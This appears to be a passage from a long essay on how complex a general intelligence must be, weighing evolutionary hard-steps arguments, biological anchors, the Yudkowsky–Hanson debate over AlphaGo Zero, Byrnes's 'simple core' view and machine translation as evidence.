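The selection effect applies only to what human evolution required. Echolocation wasn't required, so its existence is ordinary evidence about how easily it evolves. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, one theory says echolocation evolves on 1% of planets with observers like us, another says it evolves on all of them, and the two start out equally likely. Finding echolocation on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first.

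The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Its descendants include octopuses, crows and elephants, which separately evolved tool use and complex learning and memory. Getting from a simple nervous system to the abilities of a crow therefore probably does not take extraordinary luck.

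All these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so extraordinary luck could still have played a part before their lineages split. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved many times but always used light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of the ancestor's neurons might similarly have made large brains possible. We also don't know whether the brain of an octopus or a crow could evolve into a generally intelligent one, so these animals may show only that a limited kind of intelligence is easy to evolve.

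No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The last stage of its evolution may be very hard, or the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans occupy the niche of dominant tool user and are the only surviving hominins, so we might well be alone at this level even if the last stage is easy.

### What the timing shows

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that human evolution depended on a few *hard steps*. A step is hard if its average waiting time is much longer than the period during which the planet can support life. If n such steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within the habitable period T, the share that have done so by time t is therefore

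$$P=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Humans appeared about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of perhaps 5.5 billion, or 80% of the way through. If intelligent life required one hard step, 80% of the planets where it evolved would reach it at least as early as Earth did. With seven hard steps, the share would be 21%, a figure the economist Robin Hanson also calculated. With twenty it would be about 1%, and with a hundred about one in five billion. Human evolution therefore probably didn't depend on dozens of hard steps.

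The formula can't be used to work out how unlikely each step was. Hanson illustrates this with five locks that people must pick by trial and error within an hour. The three hardest take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but the few people who succeed spend about a quarter of an hour on each of them. Their times would be about the same even if the hardest lock took a million years on average. Likewise, a step that succeeds on one planet in a hundred would leave the same record as a step that succeeds on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

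Timing is more informative about the recent past. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence. The other six would fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period very probably had at most one hard step. It could have had exactly one, and Carter suggested that "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" was a hard step.

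According to Shulman, the animal evidence and the timing leave three main possibilities. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. There may be one hard step between humans and animals such as crows or monkeys. Or the earliest brains may, by luck, have had a design that was unusually easy to extend.

Carter also thought that the late arrival of humans showed that intelligence was improbable. If intelligence usually evolved in much less than 4 billion years, he argued, it should have appeared sooner on Earth. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that slow geological change could explain the delay. Early Earth may have been unable to support complex cells, animals or humans, so each could evolve only after the environment had changed.

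The record fits both explanations. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, as Carter's model predicts. Each step seems to have happened only once, but a step can look unique because every other lineage that took it died out. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but their alternative means that the late appearance of intelligence isn't strong evidence that intelligence is improbable.

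### A short program can be hard to find

A design can be simple and still be hard to find. A program of 1,000 bits fits in about three lines of code, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length. If only one of them worked, and programs that nearly matched it did no better than the rest, no search could find it within the lifetime of the universe.

A longer design may be much easier to find than a shorter one. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try all of them, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, 1,000 tries are enough. Evolution works like the clicking lock when each small change helps, because useful changes spread before the next ones appear. It can therefore find long designs, but it might never find a short one that is useless until complete.

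*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an essay by a LessWrong writer called Squark, conjectures that general intelligence is extremely hard to find. It uses a measure that adds running time to description length:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}\bigl(|p|+\log_2 T(p)\bigr)$$

Here x is the code of an intelligent program, p is any program that prints x, and T(p) is the number of steps p takes. If Kt(x) is k bits, Levin's method takes roughly 2ᵏ steps to find x from scratch, plus the time to test candidates. The conjecture is that highly intelligent programs have a large Kt.

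A small program can still have a large value on this scale. Kt(x) is never much more than the length of x, because a program can print x directly. At 400 bits, the search would already take too long for the imaginary computer that used every atom in the universe, yet 400 bits is only 50 characters. So the conjecture is compatible with a tiny M, although it doesn't imply one.

Squark supports the conjecture with analogies, but admits that they are far from a proof. A general intelligence would be a "magic wand" because people could give it any problem, and mathematics often rules out methods that would solve everything. Finding the best program of a given length also resembles the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast method.

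Squark suggests that, if the conjecture is true, evolution succeeded through extraordinary luck, which the selection effect hides. Squark's account divides human intelligence into two modules. The easy module, E, can improve through ordinary selection, and the hard module, H, contains most of the complexity. In this account, an early version of E first worked with a crude substitute for H. Then H appeared by chance, perhaps in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and selection quickly adapted E to use it. This would explain how a hard step could come so shortly before rapid progress.

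The 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, at about 10,000 people each, produced about 3 billion births. If H had 1,000 bits and had to appear complete, the chance that any of those births produced it would be less than one in 10²⁹¹. Squark assumes an infinite universe, in which even an event this unlikely happens somewhere.

Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Many problems that are hard in the worst case have good approximate solutions. Finding the most intelligent program of a given length may be infeasible, but finding one as intelligent as a person could be much easier. Squark accepts that this is possible.
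- Octopuses, dolphins and some birds are intelligent without being closely related to us, which leaves little room for a hard module.
- Machines at the time could beat people at chess but couldn't see or move as well as a chimpanzee. This suggested that the abilities people share with chimpanzees are the harder ones to design.
- Brains grow from DNA reliably, so people could copy the process even if it first arose by luck. Squark agrees, and expects advanced AI to come from copying the human brain's hard module.

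The success of language models is stronger evidence against the conjecture. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that simple training on text prediction produced at least weak versions of general reasoning, although nobody had worked out the necessary algorithms. If reasoning required a module that could be found only through astronomical luck, this training should have failed. Squark could fairly reply that the text came from people who already had the module, so training partly copied it. But training still had to find a program that could reproduce the reasoning in the text, and it did so through small improvements. The essay also says that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard these algorithms are to find, which is a safe inference only if evolution on Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

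### The genome and evolution as yardsticks

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a version of the evolutionary argument in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. They estimate that the insects alive at any time have about 10²⁴ neurons, and all animals together about 10²⁵. Simulating that many for a billion years in a one-year run would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Their figures for the simplest models of neurons give a low end of about 10³⁴ instead.) The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction in computation might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

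*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used similar estimates to predict when AI would transform the economy. The forecast combined six guesses, or "anchors", about the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. One anchor was based on the genome and another on evolution, and each had a weight of 10%.

The genome anchor assumes a system with one parameter for each byte of the genome, or about 750 million. The system would run at 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Cotra's estimate for a human brain. Because evolution selected genomes by the outcome of a whole life, each training example would last between one and 32 years. The median estimate for training was 3 × 10³³ operations, which implies roughly two billion examples.

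Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build the kind of system the genome anchor describes, because it would use each parameter millions of times per step, while ordinary networks use each one between about one and 100 times. Cotra also guessed that a system would need to be at least a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as well as a person. Mice have a genome about as long as ours, and by the anchor's reasoning, training a system of that size would have cost only about $2.25 million. Nobody had built one, which Cotra took as evidence against the anchor. The anchor also can't be evidence that a description as short as the genome is enough when the reference machine is a computer, because it assumes this.

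For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. The typical animal was a tiny worm that performed about 10,000 operations per second, and about 10²¹ of them were alive at once. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's numbers give a similar total if each neuron needs only one operation per second. Neither total includes the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, and both count only one planet. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, reliably repeating evolution's success would take about a million times as much computation.

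Cotra expected 10⁴¹ operations to be more than enough. By this count, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than one second of evolution. Yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first animals with neurons.

Cotra's forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to better algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but efficiency tripled every year. Together with larger computers, this increased effective computation 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. According to Alexander, the extreme anchors hardly affected the forecast, because the high and low ones cancelled out. The forecast's failure is therefore weak evidence about the genome and evolution anchors.

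The AI systems that followed are a better test of those anchors. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year would bring the total to the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations using 2020 methods. That is about 20,000 times less than the genome anchor and nearly a trillion times less than the evolution anchor, yet AI systems can already do many tasks that take skilled people hours. Finding capable programs has therefore taken much less computation than evolution used. This comparison somewhat understates the computation needed, because the systems learned from text written by people, and their total leaves out the computation evolution used to produce human brains.

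The genome anchor's parameter count, 750 million, is still untested. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many, and developers mostly went on to build larger models. Their success with large networks doesn't show that a network of the anchor's size would fail.

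## One general mechanism or many parts: the dispute over AlphaGo Zero and after

Evolution's success shows that a design for general intelligence exists, but not whether it must be one general mechanism or many specialised parts. AI programs offer another way to study this, because developers can remove parts and see what happens. In 2017 DeepMind did this with its Go program to produce AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without human examples and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a champion. Yudkowsky called this evidence for general mechanisms, while Hanson replied that it was hardly evidence at all.

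### What AlphaGo Zero left out

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had many parts, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One neural network, trained first on the games of human experts, suggested moves, and another estimated who was winning. The program also used handcrafted features, which are facts about a position that programmers expected to be useful. To help judge a position, it played quick games from that position to the end.

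AlphaGo Zero has no human games, handcrafted features or quick playouts. A single network looks at the stones on the board, along with the recent history of the game, and produces a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. Its parameters start out random, and training repeats these steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position with 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of play to a position that the search hasn't examined yet, and the network evaluates it.
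2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the results of the search and its forecasts move closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

At each point in a simulation, the search picks the move *a* with the highest value of

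$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here s is the position, Q is the average forecast for the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search starts with moves the network rates as probable and then tries those it has visited less. The search usually finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network can learn from the search, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

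After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. The table compares this larger network with two earlier versions on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games and handcrafted features | Networks | Elo rating |
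|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | two | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | one | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | one | 5,185 |

The most informative comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human knowledge. Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was rated 1,446 points above it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on discarding human knowledge. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, also give most of the credit to the new algorithm. But the human knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much. When Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, it predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day.

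AlphaGo Zero kept some knowledge of Go. Its developers gave it the exact rules, a network suited to the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI system might suddenly improve until it far surpassed everything else. Yudkowsky called this "foom" and, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, expected it to take weeks or hours. They disagreed partly about what makes a system capable. In Yudkowsky's recollection (*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, 2017), Hanson thought that a system's architecture, or overall design, mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and special-purpose components from many companies.

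AlphaGo Zero looked like a counterexample. People had spent centuries working out the tactics and standard opening sequences of Go, and DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge and got a stronger player. A single laboratory did this with a simpler program than before, without a market of specialised components. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky had expected such rapid gains from AI that improves itself, but here a better and simpler architecture was enough.

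Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo Zero wasn't generally intelligent, but argued that if progress depended on accumulated detail, it should have done so in narrow fields too. He also anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He argued that saving Hanson's position would require assuming that the real world contains vital facts that people took centuries to collect and that even a very fast AI couldn't absorb quickly. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because the world would end if people relied on it and it was false. He wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

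A week after DeepMind's announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the published method. Its code contains the rules of Go but no strategy; its strategy is all in the trained network. Leela Zero gave one part of the argument more support by showing that other people could reproduce the learning program from a description in a research paper.

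### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that computer science has long had simple tools that outperform people. Computers sort lists far better than we do, and linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, makes superhuman predictions using little more than matrix inversion. Each of these tools works in many fields, yet together they have come nowhere near general intelligence. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of the same kind. He expected people to find more and doubted that this was the last one they would need.

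He also appealed to experience with software, where programmers have many powerful tools but solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, and where the main difficulty is usually managing that complexity. Hanson argued that architecture matters much less in such systems than a large amount of detail. He rejected the view that, with enough good tools, a few obvious combinations would handle nearly every task in the economy, but he admitted that neither this view nor his own was easy to prove wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is arguably one, and until there are artificial ones, people could study the broadest systems available. A single capable system that relies mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence for either view.

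A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could be right. Suppose a tool as good as AlphaGo Zero appears every five years on average if intelligence rests on a few general mechanisms, and every ten years if it needs many parts. Discovering one favours the first theory by two to one. But the chance of exactly one such discovery in seven years is about 35% under both theories, because the years without a discovery favour the second theory by enough to cancel this advantage. Whether AlphaGo Zero is evidence for Yudkowsky's view therefore depends on how often such tools had appeared before.

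Some readers thought Hanson had counted wrongly, because AlphaGo Zero replaced a complicated combination of parts and played better without them, rather than just adding another tool to the collection. Similar neural networks had also displaced specialised methods in image recognition and Atari video games, so one reader counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth such case rather than the first. These are good answers to the claim that AlphaGo Zero shows almost nothing, but they don't answer Hanson's point about breadth, because all of these systems were narrow.

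Another reader asked what Hanson meant by complexity, since an untrained network is very different from the same network after ten million games. The distinction matters for the minimum because the detail a system learns doesn't lengthen its learning program. Hanson's evidence from software concerns detail that people wrote by hand, and AlphaGo Zero shows that, for Go at least, learning can replace handwritten detail. One could object that training data should count too, since otherwise a programmer could call any program "data" and count only the interpreter. But AlphaGo Zero generated its own games from the rules, so its data adds almost nothing to the length of its description.

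### How far the method reached beyond Go

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz listed the properties that make Go suitable for this method. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, the possible moves are limited and known, and there is a clear winner. The current position also contains almost everything a player needs to know. Few real problems have all these properties.

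AlphaGo Zero depends heavily on search and on a perfect copy of the game. Without search, its network has an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Search adds more than 2,100 points, and it works because the program can try out moves in that copy, whereas an engineer or a doctor has no perfect copy of the world to experiment on.

AlphaGo Zero also had unlimited practice. A reader estimated that a serious player who plays two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played more than 110 times as many in its three-day run. Human players also learn a lot from solving Go problems and discussing games, so counting games understates their practice, but they still learn from far less experience.

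The readers also disagreed about chess. Mowshowitz expected the method to work with almost no changes. Another reader thought it would lose to Stockfish, a leading conventional program, because chess depends more on tactics that fast search can find. Less than two months later, DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), which applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network design and nearly all settings were the same for each game. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish had many handcrafted rules, such as those for pawn structure, king safety and pairs of bishops, while AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game.

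*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. But AlphaZero used far more computing power than Stockfish. One reader roughly estimated that its chips had about 5,000 times the processing power, and that Stockfish with that much extra power might have scored about 80% against ordinary Stockfish, compared with AlphaZero's 64%. Handcrafted detail may therefore still have helped on equal hardware, which fits the tradeoff in k(x, y) between a program's length and its running time.

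Silver and colleagues also trained a separate network for each game. Both sides could claim this result, since the developers wrote one general learning program, but each network it trained could play only one game.

In 2019 DeepMind removed another piece of built-in knowledge, the game rules its earlier programs had used to look ahead. Its new program, MuZero, had to learn its own model of each game instead. It matched or exceeded earlier programs at Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, so the method doesn't need exact rules in advance. But MuZero still had a clear score to maximise and could practise as often as its developers liked.

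### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky named evidence that would count against Hanson but didn't say what would change his own view. His argument implies that Hanson's position would have looked better if strong AI in each new field had required its own components and a store of human knowledge.

Hanson was more specific in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He expects intelligence to resemble industry, where a few tools are very general but most of the value lies in many specific ones. He would reconsider if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system, or an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He saw AlphaGo as a large step, but no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing. He also cited an analysis in which AlphaGo was on trend after adjusting for the computing power it used.

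Hanson also proposed an experiment in which researchers would build systems with different architectures, vary the amount of work that goes into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. A better architecture that improved performance by 10% would be worth having but wouldn't change much. If it made a system 10 or 100 times better, one team could suddenly pull far ahead.

The AlphaGo Zero paper already contained a small study of this kind. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and paired each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of games, so architecture mattered a lot in Go. But Elo points don't convert directly into the factor Hanson asked about, and a similar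 test on a broad set of tasks would be more relevant.

The evidence from primates so far mostly suggests that the human brain is an enlarged and adjusted ape brain. This favours Hanson, who attributes most of the human advantage to culture. But it isn't necessarily evidence for many specialised parts, because the ape brain might also rely on a general mechanism.

With language models, general mechanisms turned out to matter more than Hanson had expected, but accumulated knowledge stayed important as something to learn from. Hanson had predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc, a large database of facts that people entered by hand, well before it could use ordinary human writing, but the opposite happened. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's post that the same argument now applied to language, since a simple, standard network with a lot of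 computing power had beaten many specialised programs. But GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had discarded human knowledge. Another reader had pointed out in 2017 that most of what people know comes from other people, and that a general AI would be in the same position.

### The argument that general intelligence isn't compact

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* uses evidence from the brain, rather than from software, to argue that general intelligence has many parts. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and very rarely the reverse happens. If one general mechanism handled all images, the two abilities should fail together. Even face recognition becomes more specialised with experience. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months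 they are better with human faces. Adults who practise chess, typing or the piano may also develop dedicated circuits for them. The essay concludes that people become good at new tasks by building specialised circuits, and that the general part of the brain is mainly a system for building them.

The essay also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that a method does well only if it suits the problems it is used on. It suggests that the brain's many specialised parts may be a sign that the world isn't regular enough for a single method.

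Most of this evidence concerns the trained system. A baby whose face recognition narrows with experience is learning from the faces around it, as a general learner would. The essay notes that children recover better from damage to the face region. AlphaZero shows how one short learning program can produce several specialists, so specialised circuits in adults don't imply a complicated innate design. The essay also allows that evolution may have got stuck with a brain of many parts.

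A commenter on the essay proposed three kinds of intelligence instead of two. A system might apply one process to everything, generate special processes as it needs them, or have a fixed set of special processes and do badly outside their range. The author replied that the "ensemble" hypothesis mostly meant the second kind. Read that way, the hypothesis conflicts much less with the idea of a short learning program, because the generator could be short even if it produced thousands of specialised circuits.

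The commenter also doubted that a regular world must favour a single method. A search for the highest points on a flat plain with a hundred sharp peaks is easy for anyone who knows where the peaks are, but each peak needs separate treatment. The best approach in such a world may be a general way of learning specialised methods.

A version of Hanson's view also fits this picture. People clearly don't have innate modules for chemistry or software engineering, since our ancestors practised neither. But the brain might achieve its range by combining many innate tools, each for a small part of a problem, just as a saw, a drill and a screwdriver can together build wardrobes and much else. This version implies a longer learning program. Adult specialisation can't confirm or refute it, so the evidence would have to come from how much of the brain's structure is innate.

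### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core"

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds a view close to Yudkowsky's but doesn't think language models have the necessary mechanism. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and offers the human cortex as an existence proof. In his view, the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with about 100 million repeating units and a design that fits in a small genome. The same brain, without modification, later invented farming, science and rockets, none of which its ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but no simulation based on them does anything like what a real cortex does, so Byrnes concludes that nobody has found the algorithm yet.

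He expects it to need very little computation, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Once such a system does anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He draws an analogy to AlphaZero, arguing that it takes a lot of work to get a self-taught program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that.

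A small genome could still encode a complex core, since the genome's limit of about 100 megabytes is some 4,000 times the size of *nanoGPT*'s code. The claim that the core is simple therefore rests mostly on the uniformity of the cortex, where the evidence is suggestive but limited.

Hanson had raised a problem with this kind of inference in the AI Impacts interview. Most programs spend nearly all their time in a few lines of code. The brain runs everything in parallel, so its equivalent of those few lines would take up most of its volume. Someone might understand 90% of the brain's volume as one simple algorithm and still understand the equivalent of only 100 lines in a 100,000-line program. The other lines would rarely run but could be essential. Byrnes answers that the other parts of the brain either don't matter for AI or do things that researchers already know how to program, such as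 learning from rewards. He could be right, but nobody has built a working system that combines the cortex's algorithm with those known parts.

Critics also point out that language models already have a short recipe. One suggested that a 30-page guide could explain its core, yet researchers needed many years to get from that core to current systems. A simple core therefore needn't lead to a sudden jump. The same critic thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn, and expects that it would work much worse if reduced to the complexity of a language model's learning algorithm. If so, the human brain would be a poor guide to the minimum complexity of a general intelligence, since language models are simpler and may already be on the way to becoming one.

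The AlphaZero analogy also has a weakness, because chess and Go programs took many years to progress from ordinary to champion level, and programs that relied on handcrafted rules and human games became strong before self-play overtook them. Evolution also had to build the brain in steps that were each useful, so partial versions of its algorithm should do something. Byrnes's supporters reply that a person who copies a steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place, even though inventors developed it through cruder engines that worked. These arguments are mostly about how quickly a new kind of AI would improve, and they don't settle the length of its learning program.

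Byrnes has revised his view of language models a little. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he said he should never have predicted that they would "plateau", since even chess programs continue to get better at chess. He admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how much they can do. He still thinks they will always fall short of the brain in some respects, especially on problems unlike anything in their training data. His reason is that they get their abilities mainly by imitating human writing, while people get theirs from planning and from learning by reward.

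He points out that language models train on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, so he could be right that the brain has a more efficient learning algorithm. But general intelligence may not require that efficiency.

### How much would have to be new

Even if Byrnes is right that language models lack something, the missing part might be small. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander arranges AI methods in a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind language models, from 2017. Alexander expects general intelligence to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and thinks it will probably use deep learning too. Even Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent critic of language models, thinks the first general systems may come from deep learning.

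To estimate the wait for another advance of the same size, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. One form of the rule gives the chance of a successor within s years as

$$P=\frac{s}{t+s}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so this method gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives about a 24% chance of an advance as important as that one within five years. Each estimate is based on the date of a single discovery, so the numbers are very rough. Both also depend on one more advance being enough, whereas Hanson would expect many to be needed.

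For estimating the minimum complexity of general intelligence, what it builds on matters more than when it arrives. If it needs only a short addition to deep learning, its whole learning program could be short, because the existing part fits in a few hundred lines plus the libraries it calls. We can't draw the same conclusion about the human brain from the size of what evolution added to the ape's brain, because nobody knows how long a description the ape's brain needs.

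## Translation and writing as evidence about the minimum

In 2017, a reader of Hanson's reply about AlphaGo Zero pointed out that the debate depended on how complex a general intelligence has to be. One evolved example, the reader wrote, "sets an upper limit, but is very weak evidence about the minimum." The reader asked Hanson what evidence about the minimum there could be, and suggested that programs with fairly simple designs and very large datasets were becoming good at translation and writing. The reader considered this clear but weak evidence that simple AI systems could produce many of the things a moderately capable mind can. If Hanson disagreed, the reader asked, which successes and failures did he expect in the short term?

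Success at translation, like success at Go, gives no upper bound on the complexity of general intelligence, but it can still make a low minimum more likely. How much more likely depends on whether translating and writing well require general intelligence. For decades, many researchers thought they did.

### Why translation seemed to require general intelligence

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that the program had 250 words and six grammar rules, yet it led people to expect high-quality automatic translation in the near future. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem at MIT, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954) that translating a novel takes imagination, some creative ability, and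 knowledge of the author's life and society. By 1960 he had given up on fully automatic, high-quality translation of any kind of text for the foreseeable future.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his case on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen. The story gives no sizes, so a program that had only the text and a dictionary could not tell which meaning was right. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had argued that enough surrounding words would settle the meaning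 of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for intelligent readers.

His colleagues usually replied that somebody could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even that might not be enough, since people know endlessly many facts by inference. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

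He also warned against taking partial success as a sign that the problem was nearly solved. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. Even if a program cut these to about eighty, he expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, with a few percent forever out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1962) extended the forecast to scientific and technical texts, where he thought automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator's work.

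Computer scientists later called tasks like this *AI-complete*, by analogy with NP-complete problems, meaning that a machine could do them only if it could do everything else that human intelligence can. Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn every problem in a large class into that one. Nobody has proved anything similar for translation, but the argument might go like this. Suppose an English text says that a doctor is a woman if a certain enormous number is prime and a man otherwise. German has different words for male and female doctors, so the translator has to find out whether the number is prime. An author could hide any question in a text this way.

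A perfect translator of every possible text would therefore need to be able to answer any question, which no human translator can do. Ordinary documents rarely contain passages that require this ability. Translation might therefore be AI-complete in the worst case and still require much less than general intelligence for nearly everything people want translated. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof about human-like AI failed because of the same difference between the worst case and the usual one.

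### Chess, translation and Hofstadter's changes of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar forecast about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In February 1996, Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov. Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

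Hofstadter concluded that chess does not require general intelligence, but he could instead have concluded that general intelligence requires less complexity than he had thought. Both interpretations are possible whenever a simple program succeeds at a supposedly difficult task, but only the second lowers our estimate of the minimum. The first was clearly right for Deep Blue, which had special hardware for searching chess positions and could not translate a letter.

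In a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, Hofstadter tested Google Translate and argued that it processed text without understanding it. One of his test sentences described a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". The program's French version was "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the point because *sa* can mean either "his" or "her". A person who understood the sentence would notice this and add a word or two to make clear whose car was whose. Hofstadter thought machines could in principle understand language, but were a very long way from doing so.

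By 2023 he had changed his mind. In an interview that July, he said some of his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing. He had assumed that deep thought needed loops, and he could not see how it could come from a network that passes signals in only one direction, as language models do for each word they produce. He still disliked their prose, and in another *Atlantic* essay that month he complained that a piece GPT-4 had written in his voice was nothing like him. But this time he concluded that intelligence itself might be simpler than he had believed, in addition to one more task being easier than it looked.

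If people always explained a success by saying the task was easy, no success would count as evidence. They can avoid this by saying in advance how surprising a success would be.

### How much a success should change the estimate

Suppose that "low complexity suffices" means that a learning program of a few thousand lines could become generally intelligent, given enough data and computing power. Someone gives this a probability of 0.30. If it is true, they think there is a 0.9 chance that simple programs will learn to translate and write well. If it is false, they still put the chance at 0.6, because these tasks may need much less than general intelligence. After the programs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

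$$P(\text{low complexity suffices}\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.9\times 0.30}{0.9\times 0.30+0.6\times 0.70}=\frac{0.27}{0.69}\approx 0.39$$

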